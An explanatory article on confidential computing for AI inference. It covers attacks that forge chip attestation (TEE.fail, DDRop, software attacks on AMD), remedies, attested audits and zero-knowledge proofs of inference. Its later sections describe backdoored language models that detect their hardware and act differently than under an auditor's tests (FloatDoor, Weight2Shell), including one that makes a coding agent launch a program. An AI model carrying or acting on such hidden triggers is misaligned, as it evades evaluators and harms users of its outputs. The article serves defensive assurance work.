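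Some customers can avoid the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* also ran Llama2 7B on Intel processors with TDX, which do encrypt their memory. TDX reduced throughput by about 5–10%. The processors were much slower than a confidential H100 but cheaper to rent. The H100 cost up to twice as much per token for small batches of requests, and about the same for batches of 128. A hospital that runs a small model for a few doctors might therefore get stronger memory protection for less money with these processors.

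## How has chip attestation been defeated?

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that exploits weaknesses in memory encryption to steal the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. Anyone with the key can sign a report with any contents.

A customer who accepts a report makes four assumptions:

- The signing key is secret.
- The measurements are complete, so no unmeasured code can change what the software does.
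- The reference values describe software that deserves trust.
- The report comes from the machine that will do the work.

The signature can be perfectly valid even if one of these is false.

### How TEE.fail steals a key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers with Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the 4th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the affected processors. The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a cloud company already has.

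The recording contains only encrypted data. However, the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose that a program writes the bits of a secret to one address, one after another, and the attacker records

7F, 7F, C2, 7F, C2

The attacker doesn't know which ciphertext stands for 0, but the secret must be either 00101 or 11010. A 256-bit secret written this way would have only two possible values instead of 2²⁵⁶. Real programs handle keys in more complex ways, but the same weakness let Chuang and colleagues recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

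Intel's older design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some protection in the server design so that it could cover up to 1 TB.

The stolen key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on every security patch would still have accepted the forged reports. The attacker can also use the key on a different computer that has no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. On AMD's processors, the team recovered keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

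### Borrowing a GPU's report

TEE.fail defeated the attestation of confidential GPU services without breaking into an NVIDIA GPU or stealing its key. This was possible because a customer of such a service gets one report from the host processor and another from the GPU, and trusts the software described in the first to use the GPU identified in the second.

Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Nothing in the GPU's report tied it to a particular virtual machine, so the combination passed. They demonstrated this on an application that hosted programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala's software for confidential services. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection, so a user would have seen proof of confidentiality even though the operator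 could read every prompt.

A nonce doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can pass it to a GPU somewhere else and return the answer.

### Other attacks on the memory connection

Four recent attacks use an interposer. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Targets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
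| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | False measurements in genuine TDX reports |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. SC Media reported that WireTap extracted a key in 45 minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the weakness is in the hardware and has no easy fix. DDR5's new command format blocks Battering RAM's method, so for a while newer servers seemed vulnerable only to passive attacks.

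*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits the lack of "freshness" in the memory encryption, which means the processor can decrypt what it reads but can't tell whether it is the latest version. An interposer board silently discards selected writes, so old data stays in memory and the processor treats it as new. Someone has to visit the server once to install the board, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software.

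On Intel TDX, an attacker starts their own backdoored virtual machine, then replaces its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The processor signs the false measurement with its genuine key, so there is no leaked key to revoke.

The team could also expose another customer's virtual machine by switching it into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so the chance of ten failing in a row is about one in a thousand. The attacker can then restore the original data, and the victim's attestation status doesn't change. This attack works only in TDX's default memory mode, but the forged measurement also works in the stronger optional mode.

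### Attacks that need only software

A cloud company's administrator can attack a server without physical access to it. In 2026, researchers published several software-only attacks on AMD SEV-SNP, which is meant to withstand this kind of attacker.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, stole the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each firmware version its own key, so that breaking into old firmware doesn't let anyone impersonate new firmware. In simplified form, the value behind the key for version v is

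K_v = H^(255 − v)(s)

Here, s is the chip's secret seed and H^(n) means applying a hash function n times. Someone who has the value for version 3 can hash it once to get the value for version 2, but can't work backwards to version 4. Someone who has s can calculate the value for every version. Shen and Qin could therefore forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD hadn't released yet.

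Shen and Qin's attack starts with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD's fix relied on the old firmware being unable to reveal the keys for newer versions, and they showed that it can. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. This is a poor answer, since the flaw is in permanent code and attackers can always go back to the old firmware and exploit it.

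Two other attacks, both from ETH Zurich, interfere with the security processor that signs the reports, without stealing the key. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirects traffic inside the AMD chip during startup, so that the security processor continues as if it had set up the memory protections when it has not. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. *Mior* (2026) achieves a similar effect by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. Both attacks let the attacker read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge valid reports.

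AMD does accept responsibility for defending against some of these software attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD lists firmware against Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers a further update in December, which cloud companies then have to install. A customer can normally refuse a machine that reports older firmware, but on a Milan server the reported version could be forged.

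An attacker may not need to forge anything if the measurements are incomplete. The host gives each virtual machine a set of tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain code. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host used the tables to inject code into the operating system of a confidential virtual machine. The startup measurements didn't cover the tables, so the attestation report looked normal.

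Reference values can also be a problem. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but not the source code. Customers can confirm that they are running Google's file, but would have to reverse engineer it to find out what it does.

### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD both say that interposer attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had said that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data.

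The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud company, which has possession of the machine. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE is meant to separate who runs the chip from who secures it. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that someone could get the brief access DDRop needs through technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery or government orders.

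The chipmakers did document the limits, and a $159 board is unlikely to go unnoticed in a well-run data centre. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's sites, and notes that an interposer attack there would involve several people, any of whom might report it. But excluding such attacks is hard to reconcile with the promise that customers needn't trust the cloud company. Even the industry's own Confidential Computing Consortium expects the technology to deal with an attacker who monitors a connection inside the machine.

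The risk from TEE.fail depends on who has physical access to the server. The attack adds little risk for a developer who rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears other tenants or remote hackers, because they can't install the board it requires. But a developer who fears the cloud company itself has to rely on the company's guards and procedures, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

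The risk is greatest on networks that let anyone contribute a server with a valid attestation report, as some blockchain projects did. An attacker can then own the server and work on it at home. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had other admission checks or added them.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

NVIDIA could stop attackers from borrowing a report from a stranger's GPU by making each GPU's report identify the virtual machine that shares the GPU's encryption keys. But someone with an Intel processor's stolen key could still connect a real GPU to an unprotected program and forge an Intel report for that program, so the fix works only if the processor's key stays secret. In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid still described the check as an Intel report plus an NVIDIA report.

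Binding a report to the customer's connection is also difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the two, and none stopped an attacker from showing the customer a genuine server's report while the customer encrypted data for a malicious server. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

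Proof of location is meant to show that the machine is in a secure site. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two methods. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the cloud company signs a statement that it owns a processor with a certain identity, and the customer checks that the same identity appears in the attestation report. DCEA links the virtual machine to a separate security chip in the server, checks the hypervisor, and uses time limits to detect reports relayed from elsewhere. It is harder to set up. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach work for Flashbots, which developed DCEA, but they concede that Intel's simpler method may be enough for an ordinary cloud contract.

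Either method would have exposed a forged report from a server in someone's garage, but a dishonest cloud company could still take an endorsed machine out of the building and keep using it until the endorsement expired. Adoption is also patchy. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds signed evidence of where a virtual machine was running, but Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines didn't. Intel hadn't released the tools for its method, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

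Intel's optional cryptographic memory integrity mode, available on the 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But it doesn't let the processor recognise old data, so DDRop can still forge a measurement.

A processor could detect old data by keeping a counter for each block of memory and protecting the counters with a tree of checks. The tree gets deeper as memory grows. With 64-byte blocks and each check covering eight items in the level below, 512 MB needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve, and a single read may have to go through many of them. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong cryptography. The alternative they describe is to build the memory into the processor's package, where an interposer can't easily reach it, but this limits its size. Chuang and colleagues report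 that Intel can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so any fix of this kind has to wait for new chips.

Revoking a stolen key helps only if somebody notices the theft. A server's operator can reset the identity of its Intel processor, which invalidates old endorsements, but an attacker who still has access to the machine can steal the new key. More strictly, customers can accept only processors on a list of those they know to be in secure places. This is practical for a company with a few hundred servers, which could block a stolen key by removing the affected processor from the list.

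Customers can also run the same calculation with several cloud companies and compare the results, which improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. Suppose that each of four companies has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all four are dishonest is about one in 160,000. But all four have the customer's data, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 19%.

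## Does a trusted chip make a deployed model trustworthy?

Suppose that none of those attacks has happened and that the attestation report is accurate. A hospital that uses a hosted model then knows what software the chip is running. To conclude that the model is fit to use, it needs a longer argument:

1. These weights passed a good evaluation.
2. The service loaded the same weights.
3. Approved software runs them.
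4. The chip computes correctly.

Attestation is direct evidence for the third step, and it can support the second if the software measures the weights as well as the programs. It helps less with the fourth, because a genuine chip with a planted circuit or failing memory can still produce a normal report. It provides no evidence that the evaluation in the first step was good, because a model has a hash whether or not it was tested well. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes this point about closed software in general.

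### Linking the weights to the evaluation

A GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, not the model loaded afterwards. Imamura describes how to add the weights. The inference server runs in a confidential virtual machine, and its code is public, so the customer can check the server's measurement independently. When the server loads the weights, it calculates their hash and adds it to the attestation evidence, for example in a report field reserved for such data. Once the customer has checked the server, they can rely on this hash. If it matches the one in the evaluation record, the evaluator and the service used the same file, and the customer never has to see the weights.

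The hashes must match exactly, which causes trouble when developers quantise a model (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory), because the quantised file has a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes quantising the model inside a TEE, which then signs a statement linking the two hashes. This proves where the smaller model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. Researchers have built backdoors that appear only after quantisation, so evaluators should test the version that the service will run.

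A hash of the weights also leaves out much of what an evaluator tests, such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), the output filter and any extra weights added by fine-tuning, so the record needs hashes of these too. The server calculates the hash only when it loads the file, so a bit that flips later in the GPU's memory won't change the hash.

### Attested audits

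Someone still has to vouch for the evaluation record, since a developer could give the evaluator a different model or invent the score. Developers don't like handing over their weights, and evaluators don't like handing over their test questions, because a developer could train on them.

Schnabl and colleagues avoid this problem by running the evaluation in a TEE. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

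When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that the model's weights match the log and stops if they don't. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove which model was driving. A hospital could do the same if a model gave a harmful answer.

The team tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model ran on CPUs because the TEE they used, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, doesn't support GPUs.

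| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The audit in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but this is the ratio between the second and third rows. At the TEE's speed, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to cut the overhead to about five times. Others have since measured losses of a few per cent on Blackwell, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower.

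Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones, so even a genuine score can mislead. If a mediocre model has a 10% chance of passing any one run because its answers vary, a developer who runs the audit 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass. Imamura advises customers to specify which audit they require. This stops a developer from choosing an easy test, but not from repeating the required one until the model passes, so the log should record every run that starts.

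An attested audit also becomes invalid if the TEE's maker revokes the firmware version it ran on, and someone then has to run the audit again. Imamura recommends running audits on a neutral third party's hardware because of physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Imamura's prototype checked Python programs, so the version for language models is still only a design.

### Can a provider prove each answer?

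A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, unlike an attested audit, which relies on the chip's maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights and the user's prompt produce that answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but creating one takes far longer.

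Most of a language model's work consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets a user check a sum without redoing it. Suppose that the provider claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 9, so the provider sends the line

g(x) = 8 + x

which equals 8 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. The user checks that 8 + 9 = 17 and then picks a random x, say 5, where the line equals 13. The provider now has to prove that two new numbers add up to 13. They come from extending the line from 3 to 2 and the line from 5 to 7 as far as x = 5, which gives −2 and 15.

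A provider that claimed a false total would have to send a false line. The false line and the true line cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives another false total. The error carries through each round until one number is left, which the user can check against the commitment. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.

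Xia and colleagues measured one prover, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Proving a single pass over a prompt of 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds on an A100, or 341 times as long as the plain calculation. They also collected figures that developers had reported for other systems and sizes:

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt | One A100 |
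| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds per generated token | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute | Server processors |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100 |

At 53 tokens per second, the system in the last row would be faster than most people read, but that is the vendor's own figure, and Xia and colleagues didn't measure the system. Results for the same system can also vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for their longest prompt.

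The same paper proposes a faster method. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The user can check them in about 12 milliseconds. However, this checks only a sample of the calculation, and each check requires about 3.4 MB of data, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

A full proof is better evidence than attestation for the fourth step, because a flipped bit or a tampered arithmetic library would make the proof fail. It doesn't help with the first step, since a provider can just as easily prove that an answer came from weights with a backdoor.

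### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has used attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple also publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and provides tools for running it on a Mac.

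Schnabl and colleagues compare their system to Apple's because anyone can "rebuild and inspect" the environment. Researchers can inspect Apple's system, but they cannot rebuild all of it from source, because Apple released the source code of only some components when it opened the system to them in October 2024. They have to analyse the rest as compiled programs, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

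Users still have to place a lot of trust in Apple, which designs the server chips and issues the certificates that identify them. Even a researcher who understood the software perfectly couldn't rule out a hidden circuit or a misused key. Apple built the service to protect privacy, and it lets outsiders check much more about that protection than an ordinary cloud service does, but the public log doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct.

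### Changing a model's answers from below

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on the layers beneath a model. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes an infrastructure compromise that could affect the model and its reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls. CNN reports that chatbots on hacked hardware can give users faulty and dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*).

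*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by Eclypsium that lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and other devices as possible entry points for attackers. Geller identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. In the report's example, a small change made while a code-writing model is running could make it more likely to weaken a security check or choose an unsafe library. This would be hard to notice because programmers make the same mistakes.

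Eclypsium sells security for AI infrastructure and NVIDIA sells confidential computing, so both companies benefit if customers worry about such attacks. A demonstration also doesn't measure how often they happen. But the main claim is credible, because GPUBreach had already sabotaged image classifiers without changing their weights.

Attestation should catch such an attack if the attacker changes the firmware or driver before the machine starts, but startup measurements won't reveal a break-in to software that is already running. The operator would then have a better chance of noticing the break-in by repeating some prompts on a separate machine.

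### The same weights on a different chip

The four-step argument also assumes that a model behaves the same on the provider's chip as it did on the evaluator's. This isn't always true, because computers round numbers. In the 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,049 doesn't exist and the chip rounds it down to 2,048. The order of addition therefore matters:

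(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

The same thing happens at 256 in bfloat16, which has fewer fraction bits. Chips split long sums among their circuits in different ways, so two GPUs running identical weights can get slightly different results. Normally this makes little difference to the answer.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) used these differences to trigger a backdoor. They trained a model to amplify the tiny discrepancies into a clear internal signal of which platform it was running on, and to behave differently depending on that signal. A version of Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code 49.0% of the time on an A100, the target, but only 15.7% of the time on an H200, where the imagined auditor tested it. Before the team added the harmful behaviour, the rate was 11.8%. Judging by these percentages, the test set probably had only about 17 tasks, run three times,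 so the figures are rough, but the gap is large.

In a simpler test, a smaller Qwen model added an invisible marker to its answers to show which of two platforms it was running on. It chose the right marker 92% of the time even when the platforms were an H100 and an H200, which belong to the same generation. Testing a model on a GPU similar to the one it will be deployed on is therefore not enough.

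In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a modified Qwen model that behaved differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes connecting the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typing "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100. The weight files had the same hash, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

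The cause was how the machines handled extremely small numbers, not the order of addition. Bfloat16 can store values below 2⁻¹²⁶, its smallest "normal" number, with reduced precision. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. The A100 returned the correct result every time, while the Mac always returned zero.

The team taught the model to call the program and then trained a tiny signal to suppress the call. The signal remains nonzero on the A100 but becomes zero on the Mac, so it no longer suppresses the call there. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) adds that the same technique made a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The harm an attacker could do with a tool call depends on what the agent has permission to run.

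These attacks pass every check on the weights and software because the loaded file is the one the evaluator tested, the server is genuine, and both chips work as their makers intended. CertiK sensibly advises testing a model where it will run. This means using the same chip, driver, server software and number format. A provider with three types of GPU, four software versions and two number formats has 24 combinations, which is too many to evaluate each one fully.

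It takes less work to evaluate one combination fully and run a smaller comparison on the rest. At the rates that Loose and colleagues measured, 50 coding tasks would have produced about 25 insecure answers on the A100 and eight on the H200. But the comparison has to test the behavior that the backdoor changes. The model's scores on two general benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the baseline, so comparing those would have revealed nothing. An attacker could also make the backdoor activate only when the prompt contains a trigger, and then even a comparison on coding tasks would probably miss it.

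Loose and colleagues found that running the model with 32-bit numbers reduced the invisible marker's success rate from 100% to below 1%. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights also worked. Using 32-bit numbers makes the model considerably slower, and the team did not test either remedy against an attacker who had planned for it. The zero-knowledge provers that Xia and colleagues measured would probably avoid the problem, because they convert the model to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order.

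### An assurance case for a medical model

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets its requirements, with evidence for each claim. Suppose that a hospital wants a hosted model to draft summaries of patients' notes, which doctors will check. The hospital trusts the cloud company's guards but not its other customers or remote attackers. Its case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When does it expire? | What would overturn it? |
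|---|---|---|---|
| The summaries are accurate enough, and known attacks rarely work | Doctors compare summaries with a sample of the hospital's own notes; testers run adaptive attacks with a stated budget | After a year, or when the weights, system prompt or type of patient changes | Too many errors in use; a new attack; signs of poisoned training data |
| The scores belong to these weights and settings | An attested audit with hashes of the weights, settings and tests | When the TEE's maker revokes the version that ran the audit | Unreported failures; a stolen signing key |
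| The service loaded the same weights | The hash in the attestation evidence | At the next restart | A different hash; signs that memory changed after loading |
| Approved software runs them | Fresh reports from the host processor and the GPU | After a day, or at any update | A revoked certificate; unmeasured code; a forged report |
| The chip computes correctly | ECC is on; a second machine repeats a sample of prompts | At the end of each month's sample | Large unexplained differences; a jump in memory errors |
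| The evaluation applies to this chip | Comparison tests on the same GPU model, driver and number format | At any change to these | Different errors or refusals on the two systems |

The time limits are judgements, and a hospital that used the model to recommend doses would want shorter ones. The expiry column matters most when something changes. If the provider updates the GPU driver, the weights keep the same hash, and attestation will pass again once the verifier has the new reference values. But the comparison tests were run on the old driver, and a hospital that checked only the attestation result would not notice that they were out of date.

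The claims are also less separate than the table suggests. A stolen attestation key would undermine the second, third and fourth at once.

As a rough guide, suppose that the claims are independent and that the hospital is 70% confident in the first and 99% confident in each of the other five. Its overall confidence is

0.7 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 67%

Perfect evidence for the other five claims would raise the total only to 70%. If testing the summaries on more patients' notes raised the first figure to 90%, the total would rise to about 86%. This hospital would therefore gain far more from a better clinical test than from a better chip.
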